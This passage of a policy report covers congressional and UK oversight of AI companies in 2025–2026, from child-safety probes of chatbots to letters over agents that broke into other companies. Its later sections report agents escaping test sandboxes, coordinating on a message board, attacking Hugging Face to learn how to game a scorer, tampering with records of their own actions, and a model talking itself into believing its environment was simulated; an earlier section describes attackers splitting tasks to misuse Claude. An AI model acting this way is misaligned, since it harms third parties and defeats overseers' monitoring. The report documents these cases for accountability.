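Google had several other reasons to publish more. Journalists and policy experts had been making the same complaints since April 2025, and Google had already promised fuller reports by then. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply that August, and in September California adopted a law requiring large developers to publish safety information about new models. In the Argon report, Google said it was expanding its reporting because fast-advancing capabilities called for "greater transparency and accountability to the public". Isaac and Larter did not mention the letter when they named the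 testers.

The details also suggest that the letter had limited influence. Google could easily have met the signatories' demands for a timetable and the dates of the outside tests, but it published neither for Gemini 3 Pro. If the letter influenced anything, it was probably Google's disclosure of the three names in December, since withholding them would have looked odd after Google had given them to TIME.

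Google also kept its discretion over outside testing. In the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind says it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which commits it to little more than the "as appropriate" in the Seoul text. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that version, called it an improvement overall but criticised its "limited external accountability".

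### What ministers and Parliament did

Clark found no breach in an answer given in July 2025, seven weeks before the letter. It is unclear whether any minister went further afterwards, or whether any of the 36 signatories at Westminster raised the complaint in a written question, a debate or evidence to a committee. The government may also have raised it privately, since UK AISI was already in regular contact with the company.

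The obvious question for the signatories to ask was narrower than the one Clark had faced. A member could ask on what date UK AISI first received Gemini 3 Pro, and whether that was before the public did. The minister might refuse to say, perhaps citing commercial confidentiality, but it would then be clearer that the question had not been answered.

Publicly, the government moved closer to Google DeepMind. The post that named the testers mainly announced a new memorandum of understanding between the company and UK AISI, which extended their work from testing to wider safety research. Google agreed to share access to its models, data and ideas, and to publish joint reports. Isaac and Larter's summary of the memorandum includes no commitment to give the institute each new model before release, or to publish the date when the company does so.

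This approach could be reasonable, because UK AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access, and a minister who publicly accused Google of breaking its word might have made the institute's work harder. Researchers with good access may also learn more about a model's dangers than a parliamentary answer would reveal. But this dependence also makes the government a poor enforcer of the Seoul commitments, because it needs cooperation from the companies it would have to criticise.

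A law could remove some of that conflict. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The committee was concerned with human rights rather than Google's model cards. The bill's effect on this dispute would depend on whether it let the regulator demand test results and dates from developers and penalise those that refused.

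## August 2025 to July 2026: congressional demands over chatbots, children and misuse

The letters to OpenAI and Google DeepMind were mostly about the companies' promises. From August 2025, members of Congress also began writing to AI companies about harm: chatbots that had hurt children, a spying campaign that used Claude, and tools that produced sexual deepfakes. Some of these members chaired committees or subcommittees, which gave them more leverage than the senators who had written to OpenAI in July 2024.

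### Hawley's first demand to Meta

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document that set rules for the company's chatbots. The rules had allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Reuters' *U.S. Senator Hawley launches probe into Meta AI policies* (2025). This alarmed members of both parties.

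Senator Josh Hawley, who had co-signed the 2023 letter to Meta about its LLaMA model, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg the next day. The Office of Senator Hawley's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025) includes the full letter. As chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, Hawley announced that the subcommittee would investigate whether Meta's AI products enabled "exploitation, deception, or other criminal harms to children" and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards.

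Hawley may have referred to criminal harm deliberately, since a crime subcommittee has a better claim to jurisdiction over crimes against children than over chatbot policy in general. Unlike the critics of OpenAI and Google, he also didn't need to argue about what a voluntary commitment meant.

He told Meta to preserve its records and gave it five weeks, until 19 September, to hand over:

- every draft and version of the standards;
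- a list of the products they covered, with the rules for enforcing them and the controls meant to protect minors;
- safety reviews and incident reports that mentioned minors, sexual role-play, self-harm and several other subjects, plus anything prepared for senior leaders on these risks;
- drafts of what Meta had told users, advertisers, regulators and Congress about minors' safety and the limits on its chatbots' medical advice;
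- documents showing who had decided to remove or revise parts of the standards, when and why.

Meta declined to comment on the letter, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Meta had already said that the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that it had removed them. That statement doesn't explain how the examples got into the document or whether anyone senior had approved them, which the drafts could have shown.

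Other senators also asked Meta about the document. The Office of Senator Schatz (2025) published a letter dated 19 August that asked which people or teams had to approve the policies for users under 18. A letter of 8 September from the Office of Senator Markey (2025) asked how Meta had "produced, approved, and used" the standards. Meta could have answered either letter in a few paragraphs, but Hawley wanted the underlying papers, which his staff could have used to check the company's account.

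Suppose, as an invented example, that a safety team warned Meta's leaders in March that a chatbot flirted with children, and that in April the company assured parents the chatbot was safe. Meta could leave the warning out of a written answer. If it handed over everything Hawley had requested, his staff could compare the dates of the warning and the drafts of the assurance.

### Five companies and fourteen requests

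On 16 September three parents told Hawley's subcommittee how chatbots had harmed their children. Zuckerberg had turned down an invitation to testify, and Hawley renewed it after hearing the parents, according to *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children*, from the senator's office.

Two days later Hawley sent document requests to Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, and to Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, the owner of Snapchat. The Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) said that Meta's answer to the August letter was due the next day. He therefore widened the investigation because of the hearing, not because Meta had missed its first deadline.

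The new deadline was 17 October. Hawley (2025) attached an annex of 14 requests in four categories to the letter to Meta. His office published one text for the letters to all five companies, so the other four probably received the same annex.

| Category | Requests | What Hawley wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal research and knowledge of harm | 3 | Safety tests involving children, any studies the company had suppressed or dropped, and warnings from outsiders |
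| Product design and engagement | 4 | Features meant to keep people using the chatbot, how it simulated relationships, and safeguards for children |
| Incidents and harms involving children | 6 | Cases involving self-harm or sexual content, numbers of users under 18, and hours of use by day and night |
| Documents | 1 | All documents related to the other 13 requests |

Some of these questions were much better than those OpenAI had received in July 2024. Hawley asked, for instance, how often someone had registered with a birth date that made them under 13, then changed it within an hour to one that made them over 13. A high number would be good evidence that a company had reason to suspect it was serving young children. Both this question and the one about use between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. are hard to answer with a general statement about taking safety seriously.

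Other requests were too broad. Hawley asked each company to identify "all instances" in which its chatbots had failed to block content about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or sexual grooming involving young users. No company could do this fully, because it would have to find every failure its own filters had missed. The senators' 2024 question about how large a misuse problem OpenAI could overlook was more realistic. The birth-date question covered users "in the State" without saying which state, and a company's lawyers could have used that to delay or narrow the answer.

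The request for "all documents" related to every question was probably an opening bid, and Hawley invited companies to discuss confidentiality with his staff.

### What the companies produced and changed

There is no public sign of what Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI or Snap gave the subcommittee, or of whether they met the deadline, though they may have provided a lot of material in confidence. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed Over Risks to Teen Safety After Senate Testimony* (2025).

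The subcommittee also does not seem to have issued a subpoena or published a report based on the documents. Hawley would have had a strong reason to publicize an outright refusal, so his silence is weak evidence that the companies gave him at least something. It is weak because he could also have lost interest once he had a bill to promote.

Meta made at least one change, removing the passages about children from its standards, before Hawley sent his first letter, so his investigation can't have caused it. Meta acted in response to Reuters, and Hawley said it did so "only after Meta got CAUGHT".

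By 14 October, three days before the second deadline, Meta had announced tighter "PG-13" limits on what teenagers could see on Instagram. *Meta’s Zuckerberg Must Explain App Changes, Senator Hawley Says* (Clifford, 2025) reported that Hawley responded by calling for Zuckerberg to come to Congress and explain his plans, and that he also wanted age checks on chatbots. The timing is consistent with the investigation having put pressure on Meta, but the parents' testimony and two months of bad press did too, and their effects are hard to separate.

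Hawley was still inviting Zuckerberg a month after the hearing. Such invitations put little pressure on a chief executive, who can decline them twice.

### Did a chair's request obtain more than the 2024 letters?

Hawley had much more formal leverage than the five senators who wrote to OpenAI in July 2024. He had opened a subcommittee investigation, so the law against false statements probably covered the companies' answers, and he could seek a subpoena.

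The need for a senior Democrat's agreement to a subpoena was probably less of an obstacle than usual, because Democrats were angry about the same conduct and several were writing to Meta themselves. This was probably the two parties' best opportunity to subpoena an AI company together.

The public nevertheless learned more from the 2024 letter. OpenAI answered it in nine days, and extracts in the press gave outsiders a fairly clear idea of what it had promised and what it had dodged. Hawley's requests produced nothing comparable, partly because he asked for internal documents. These go to committee staff, often after negotiations over confidentiality, and the committee may never publish them. A company answering a list of questions, by contrast, knows that its reply may end up in a newspaper and writes partly for that audience.

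So Hawley may have obtained more than the five senators did, and his staff would know whether he had. For anyone outside the subcommittee, the most useful thing it produced was the hearing, and the parents' testimony there did not depend on any document request to the companies.

### The GUARD Act

In autumn 2025 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who had written to Meta with him in 2023, introduced a bill to regulate chatbots for children. Mark Warner, one of the five senators behind the July 2024 letter, co-sponsored it. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

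The GUARD Act would ban companies from offering "AI companions" to anyone under 18. It defines these as chatbots designed to simulate friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapy. Companies would have to check users' ages, and chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human. The bill would also impose criminal fines of $250,000 per offence on companies whose chatbots have sexually explicit conversations with minors or encourage them to harm themselves.

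The committee narrowed the bill before approving it. An earlier draft would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that risked having sexual conversations with minors. The amended version softened this offence and limited age checks to companion chatbots. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* describes an offence that depends on knowingly seeking or producing sexual content. Prosecutors would presumably have to show what a company knew, which would make records like the ones Hawley had requested more important.

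The bill covers much of the same ground as his annex, including simulated relationships, self-harm, sexual content and users' ages. But Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it at most about two months after the October deadline, which left little time to study a large set of company documents. The parents' testimony and the Reuters report were also probably enough to conclude, without internal documents, that children should not have AI companions. At the committee's meeting in April, Blumenthal thanked the parents and said he was "done with 'trust us'", according to his office's *Blumenthal Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*.

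Some senators had doubts about the bill despite the unanimous vote. Alex Padilla, a Democrat, worried about the security of the data that companies would collect to check ages. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, voted for the bill but said it needed revisions, and had just introduced a rival bill based on parent-managed family accounts. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, opposed the bill, partly on privacy and free speech grounds. Civil liberties groups also thought its language was too broad.

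There is no public sign that the full Senate has voted on it. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that by August 2026 a Senate committee had advanced four competing proposals on chatbots and addictive design, which conflicted with a package the House had already passed. Several senators had called the House package "toothless".

### The House asks Anthropic about a spying campaign

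Hawley wrote to Meta after journalists had exposed it, but Anthropic itself published the report that attracted Congress's attention. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, to attack about 30 organisations.

Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 26 November with Andy Ogles and Josh Brecheen, the Republican chairmen of its subcommittees on cybersecurity and oversight. They asked Amodei to testify at a joint hearing on 17 December and to confirm by 3 December (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) noted that he would be the first Anthropic executive to appear before Congress about the campaign.

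Logan Graham testified under oath in Amodei's place. Graham leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities. The House Homeland Security Committee's official record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), also lists a Google vice president, a venture investor and the chief executive of Quantum XChange, a security company.

Amodei's absence was hardly a snub. The letter asked for Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but the House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) asked only for "representatives" of each company. Graham also probably knew more about the attack than Amodei did. Still, Amodei avoided questions under oath, and the committee went ahead without him.

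Graham said the attackers told Claude that they were carrying out legitimate security tests, and divided the work among many accounts so that each task looked harmless by itself. He said Claude then looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, tried to break in and sorted through what it found, while people made the main decisions. Anthropic's preliminary estimate was that one person using Claude could do the work of a ten-person team.

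During the attack, Claude frequently made things up, including passwords and claims of success, so the attackers had to check its work. Most of the break-ins failed. Graham said in his opening statement that the attackers had extracted sensitive information in only "a handful of cases", but he did not give an exact number or name the victims.

He said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, then spent ten days banning accounts, warning the targets and working with the authorities. The chairmen had praised companies that "respond rapidly to signs of misuse". Had they been more sceptical, they might have asked what the attackers stole during those two weeks and why Anthropic's systems did not link the accounts sooner. They asked no written questions and requested no documents, though members could question Graham at the hearing.

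Graham also used the hearing to ask Congress for measures Anthropic wanted, including a permanent legal basis for the government body that tests AI models, better channels for sharing information about attacks, and limits on China's access to advanced chips. After the hearing, Representative James Walkinshaw sent him one written question, about how AI safety would have to adapt to quantum computing. Graham repeated these requests in his answer.

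The committee got sworn testimony from a named witness and a public transcript, which is more than Hawley is known to have got from the five chatbot companies. The comparison is a little unfair, because Hawley was asking companies for evidence of their own misconduct, while Anthropic was describing what Chinese spies had done with its product. Anthropic had also already published most of the story and had policy reasons to tell it again.

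Ogles suggested that his subcommittee might form a working group on the subject, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. The more visible follow-up came in closed briefings. In 2026 Anthropic gave House members one that reportedly featured Graham again, and the Homeland Security Committee had another with both Anthropic and OpenAI. CyberScoop reported that members asked about America's advantage in computing power and whether the government was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Ogles was also planning a hearing related to Mythos. Closed briefings can be more candid than hearings, but the public learns only what attendees choose to repeat.

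### Hassan's letter to Hugging Face

Legislators without a committee chair's powers also continued to write letters, and some used the language of formal investigations. On 13 January 2026 eight senators wrote to six companies, including Meta, Snap and X, about users who were making sexualised images of people without their consent, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Privacy Tip 476* (2026). The copy from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) includes a "formal request to preserve all documents" on the subject. The senators were probably writing in their own names, in which case the request had little legal force.

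Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, wrote a narrower letter about the same problem on 30 July 2026. She addressed it to Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and run AI tools in their browsers. Two days earlier, WIRED had reported on research by AI Forensics, a watchdog group, into sexual deepfakes. Hassan summarises the findings in the letter, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published.

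The researchers tried nine highly ranked image-editing tools on the platform, and seven readily undressed a woman in a picture when given a six-word prompt. They also set up their own tools, which they did not advertise as sexual, and recorded what people asked for. Some 73 percent of the requests were sexual, and nearly 7 percent of those, or about 5 percent of all requests, involved a minor.

Hassan asked five numbered questions, most with several parts, and set a deadline of 20 August. She asked how many tools on Hugging Face's platform could make such images and how many the company had removed. Hugging Face had reportedly said it was technically impossible to filter prompts or scan images across the whole platform, so she asked whether it had ever tried and what exactly had stopped it.

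Hassan signed as ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee and directed replies to its staff, much as Senator Grassley had done from the Budget Committee in 2024. The Joint Economic Committee called her letter a "request" in its announcement, *Senator Hassan Presses AI Model Platform on Need to Combat Nonconsensual Deepfakes*. No reply from Hugging Face seems to be public.

She did not mention that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's own systems earlier that month.

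## August and September 2026: House Democrats question OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that broke into other companies

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know who was running the agent. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three other organisations. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led letters to both companies asking for answers and for the logs of what the AI systems did and wrote during the tests. Both companies replied, but neither released the logs.

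### What the companies disclosed

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that two of its models had escaped from a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, and the other was a more capable research model. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of very hard cybersecurity tasks. Agents (programs that work through long tasks with little supervision) running on these models used previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. OpenAI said the agents were looking for the answers to the test.

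A much fuller account came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The dates below are from that report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| May | Agents in training runs start leaving each other messages and reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this late in the month |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test. They advise that it need not stop |
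| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected software offline and cancels the agents' access to it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | A third alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
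| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI therefore had three chances to catch the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face: in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the report as an account of missed warnings. OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these tests. The company estimated in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

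Two outside groups published a 91-page report on the same day. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research studies how to keep them under control. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. They also found that, contrary to the common explanation, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make the cheating look legitimate. OpenAI said its own version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the agents gained nothing.

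Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs (CFO Dive). The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environments, had left the models connected. Stanciuc reported that one model uploaded a harmful software package that ended up on 15 real systems, and that another scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's application.

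OpenAI's agents did more to escape, since they had to find their own way onto the internet. But OpenAI discovered its agents' break-in after about a week, while the earliest one by Anthropic's agents was in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started looking for break-ins only because of OpenAI's announcement.

In early August, UK AISI reported that models from both companies had taken actions against real people or services during its own tests, and Meta said one of its models had also broken into another company.

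### The letter to OpenAI

On 29 July, Casar called for a congressional hearing, according to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*. On 10 August, he and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the letters to the two companies. Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents* reported that 29 members signed the letter to OpenAI and 22 signed the one to Anthropic. Based on the signatories' names, all 22 also signed the OpenAI letter, so 29 members signed in total.

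Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee and chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), from Casar's office. The caucus is a group of like-minded members with no power to investigate, and the signatories did not write for any committee. Legally, they were in the same position as the five senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024.

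In the letter to OpenAI, published by Casar's office (2026), the members asked the company to release the logs publicly and to answer 23 numbered questions by 24 August. About half the questions had several parts.

| Subject | Questions | What the members wanted to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timeline and models | 1, 2, 5 | When each stage happened, which models did what, and when OpenAI could have stopped them |
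| Monitoring | 8, 9, 10 | Whether OpenAI was watching the agents, whether they evaded its controls, and when it learned that models could escape |
| Earlier incidents and warnings | 4, 6, 13, 17, 18 | How often models had reached the internet or exceeded their limits, and whether anyone had warned OpenAI |
| Preparedness Framework and safeguards | 11, 14, 22 | How OpenAI had rated the models, which safeguards that rating required, and which were in place |
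| Logs, prompts and motives | Opening demand, 12, 15 | What the agents were told to do, how they reasoned, and whether they left instructions for later models |
| Telling others | 16, 21 | Whether OpenAI had reported the software flaws and the incident to those who needed to know |
| What happens next | 3, 7, 19, 20, 23 | Whether OpenAI still used these models, what it had paused and changed, and what it still didn't know |

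The members asked more precise questions than the senators had in 2024. In question 13, for instance, they asked OpenAI how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. A reply that OpenAI does not count such events would also be informative.

Question 22 most resembled the earlier letters about broken promises. The members wrote that in February 2026 OpenAI had acknowledged lacking robust tests of long-range autonomy, a model's ability to pursue a task by itself for a long time. That month it had also released a model it considered high-risk for cybersecurity without some of the safeguards its Preparedness Framework prescribed, on the grounds that the model lacked such autonomy. The members asked how OpenAI would comply with the framework now that its agents had shown this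 autonomy. The question is awkward for OpenAI because it had justified omitting the safeguards by the absence of an ability for which it lacked robust tests.

Question 7 was less useful because the members asked OpenAI to commit to guardrails that would "guarantee" no repeat, which no company could honestly promise while still finding out what had gone wrong. They also asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing AI that could recursively improve itself (by helping to build more capable successors) before it had those guardrails. OpenAI could have answered that part with a yes or no.

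### The letter to Anthropic

The members sent Anthropic 17 questions, many of them copied from the letter to OpenAI. One refers to "this forthcoming model" although the letter had not mentioned one, presumably because the phrase came from a question about OpenAI's next release. Several others were specific to Anthropic's case, as the copy from Casar's office (2026) shows. The members asked whether Anthropic had checked Irregular's test environment, why Irregular had missed the incidents, and how a Claude model had "tried and failed" to get real money.

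Anthropic had attributed the incidents to mistakes in how it set up and ran the tests, rather than to failures of alignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer does not want. It argued that the models had wrongly believed the internet was simulated. The published evidence for this seemed to be what the models had written while reasoning, but Anthropic's own research had found that such writing often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. In question 16, the members therefore asked whether Anthropic had tested the explanation in any other way, for example by examining the model's internal activity or rerunning the test under different conditions.

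Better test environments would fix most of the problem if Anthropic was right, but if the models would have broken in anyway, the company had a more serious problem that might also occur outside the tests.

Also on 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, telling them to pause development and citing their published safety commitments. Casar and Matsui asked for information rather than a pause.

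### The request to Speaker Johnson

Casar's third letter that day went to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked him to work with the relevant committees to schedule open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. They also wanted independent experts to testify. Nineteen members signed the letter, and 17 of them had also signed the one to OpenAI.

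The other leader was Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the ranking member of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, according to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), from Casar's office. She had already joined the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, in asking OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats). If she and Ogles had asked for a hearing together, Johnson might have found the request harder to dismiss than one from 19 Democrats.

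The signatories also extended the request to AI's threat to jobs, warning of unemployment not seen since the Great Depression. That may have helped attract signatures, but it gave Johnson a reason to treat the letter as part of a general argument about AI regulation. He had already said Congress should set safeguards "without smothering the whole marketplace with red tape", and his spokesman did not respond to requests for comment on the letter, MeriTalk reported. President Trump had said the previous Friday that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business".

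Johnson does not seem to have replied publicly. By September he faced pressure from a Republican as well as Democrats. Anna Paulina Luna called on him to convene a "special session on AI" after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, according to CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered on 24 August, the day of the deadline. Casar rejected its reply and OpenAI's on 2 September. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published by his office, links to both replies. This account relies on Casar's quotations from the replies and his comments on them, a Reuters report about OpenAI's reply, and the companies' own publications. Casar had an interest in stressing the gaps, so Anthropic may have said more than appears in this table.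 The last column follows Casar's (2026) letter to Anthropic.

| What the members asked for | What Anthropic supplied | What Casar says is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs | None | The logs |
| Timeline and discovery | The earliest incident was in April; the review began on 23 July | He names no specific gap, but calls the delay troubling |
| Any other incidents | A review of 141,006 runs, which found three | The dates, models and kinds of test it covered, and whether there were only three |
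| Times in the past year that internal models exceeded their limits | No answer, according to Casar | The number, whom Anthropic told, and which internal systems such a model could reach |
| Warnings beforehand | No full answer | Whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it |
| Prompts and reasoning | Some description of Mythos 5's reasoning | The task prompts and what the reasoning shows |
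| Tests of the models' stated beliefs | It had run follow-up experiments | The results |
| Attempts to get money | No full answer | The methods, and how close the model came |
| Rules for reporting incidents | No full answer | When staff must tell leaders, victims and the government |
| Future safeguards | Safeguards on its public models "would have prevented the behavior" | A guarantee, and an answer on self-improving AI |

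Casar said Anthropic had failed to fully answer most of the questions. The most serious gap is that Anthropic gave no count of earlier events. Its review covered cybersecurity tests, but its staff also use models for other work inside the company, and outsiders can't tell whether a similar review of that work would find anything.

In its reply, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had correctly recognised that publishing the package "would be a real-world attack if its environment were real", but had then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. This fits Anthropic's explanation, since the model did hold a false belief. It also gives Casar good reason to worry, because the model had considered the right answer and then rejected it. A model trying to finish a task might be inclined to believe that its environment is simulated because that belief would let it continue.

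Anthropic did not share the results of the follow-up experiments, which could help show how much of Mythos 5's behavior is explained by its false belief that the internet was not real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic reran the test 100 times after making it obvious that the internet was real. The false belief would explain most of what happened if Mythos 5 published the package in 2 of the runs, but very little if it did so in 80.

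Casar also asked new questions, largely prompted by what OpenAI had published in the meantime. He asked whether Anthropic would produce a similarly detailed report, and by what date, and whether it would hold back large training runs until METR had finished reviewing its incidents. Anthropic had committed to that review by 31 August, and Casar thanked it for doing so.

Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, such as unexpected internet traffic. He presented this as a repeat of question 4 from the first letter, but there the members had asked only whether anyone had warned the company that it was "at risk of such an incident". Anthropic could have truthfully answered no to that even if an engineer had seen strange traffic in May and ignored it. The new question is better, but it's a little unfair to blame Anthropic for not having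 answered it earlier.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late, according to Casar. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) gives the date as 2 September. The delay allowed OpenAI to refer the members to its technical report, which it published two days after the deadline.

In much of its response, OpenAI referred the lawmakers to existing material. According to Casar (2026), the company cited the report's accompanying blog post, a presentation at the Black Hat security conference, the METR and Redwood review, and reports by Hugging Face and JFrog, the maker of the software that the agents had exploited. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also developing "automated shutdown capabilities", would monitor its agents' actions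 and tools more closely, and had made it harder for models being tested to get online.

OpenAI had already described the shutdown plan in its blog post before the plan made headlines. Under its current process, an automated alert goes to researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Fully automatic shutdown is a long-term aim, and OpenAI gave no date for it in the post.

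The middle column below includes the public documents that OpenAI cited, as well as its earlier updates.

| What the members asked for | What OpenAI supplied | What Casar says is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logs | No public release; about 1,300 transcripts to METR and Redwood | The logs |
| Timeline | A dated account from May to July | He names no specific gap |
| Monitoring | An admission that its reasoning monitors were not running on these tests | Any answer about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests |
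| Earlier incidents | Descriptions of some events in May and June | How often models got online without permission or exceeded their limits, and how many cases OpenAI disclosed |
| Preparedness Framework ratings | A July promise to review the incident with its safety bodies | The level, the date, who decided, and whether the required safeguards were in place |
| Prompts and scoring | A description | The actual text |
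| Other unauthorised actions | A July statement that it had found nothing else as severe | Whether it has found them all, and how it knows |
| Data and credentials taken | An outline of what the agents accessed | What they kept, and where it went |
| Telling the authorities | No agency named, according to Casar | Whether OpenAI told law enforcement or any other agency |
| Future safeguards | Better isolation, more monitoring and a pause in some training | A guarantee, and an answer on self-improving AI |

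In its documents, OpenAI gave the members a detailed timeline, acknowledged that it had missed early signs, and explained at length why the agents had behaved as they did. This is more than Casar's word "insufficient" suggests. Before the deadline, OpenAI had also answered much of question 19, about its training pause, in an announcement that Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

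Some of Casar's criticisms are also slightly inaccurate. He complained that OpenAI acknowledged earlier activity in May and June in a footnote but declined to describe or count it. That may be true of the reply, but the technical report OpenAI published that week describes several of those events, with dates. He also wrote that OpenAI had allowed evaluations to continue after both the June and July alerts. He is right about 27 June, but on 5 July OpenAI took the compromised software offline, and it resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July after making changes. The changes did not work, but OpenAI did more than Casar implied.

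He has a stronger case about the counts. Nobody can tell from a description of a few events in May whether there were 6 or 600 like them. If OpenAI doesn't know the number, it could have said so and explained what it had searched.

OpenAI's silence about the Preparedness Framework is harder to understand. The members had asked how OpenAI rated these models before the test and whether the safeguards the framework then required were in place, which OpenAI could have answered in a few lines. If it had rated the research model before testing it, it could have given the date. Not having done so would suggest that the framework did not yet apply when the danger arose.

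OpenAI should also have found it easy to answer the question about telling the authorities. American legislators had to ask, but EU law already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Next Web noted that it is unsettled whether this rule covers the Hugging Face incident, because the model that drove the attack was an internal one that OpenAI had never put on the market. The AI Office also publishes nothing about such reports, so the European public might be no better informed than Casar.

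The reports by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood total 128 pages, and a reader has to search all of them to find that OpenAI apparently said nothing about question 11. A numbered reply would have made each gap in OpenAI's answers obvious. But the public learned far more from these reports than it usually does from a company's letter to Congress.

The letters did little to bring about the reports. By 24 July OpenAI had promised a technical report, and by 29 July it had engaged METR and Redwood, both before Casar wrote.

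### How independent was the outside review?

OpenAI relied heavily on the METR and Redwood review. Casar objected that the company had given "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access", and that they had not seen all the models' output and could study only a limited period. He also noted that the reviewers had used AI in their analysis and could not rule out errors in it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they had worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. They listed 26 June to 13 July as the dates in scope but focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt described that week as the one "OpenAI defined as in-scope", which explains why some accounts mention a single week and Casar mentions two and a half.

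"Hand-picked" is fair in that OpenAI asked these groups to do the work, but less fair if it suggests they were friendly. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, had publicly posted a 13-point list of things to investigate soon after the incident. The reviewers then published the number of agents involved, described how the agents tried to tamper with records of their own actions, and contradicted OpenAI's first explanation of the motive. They also stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

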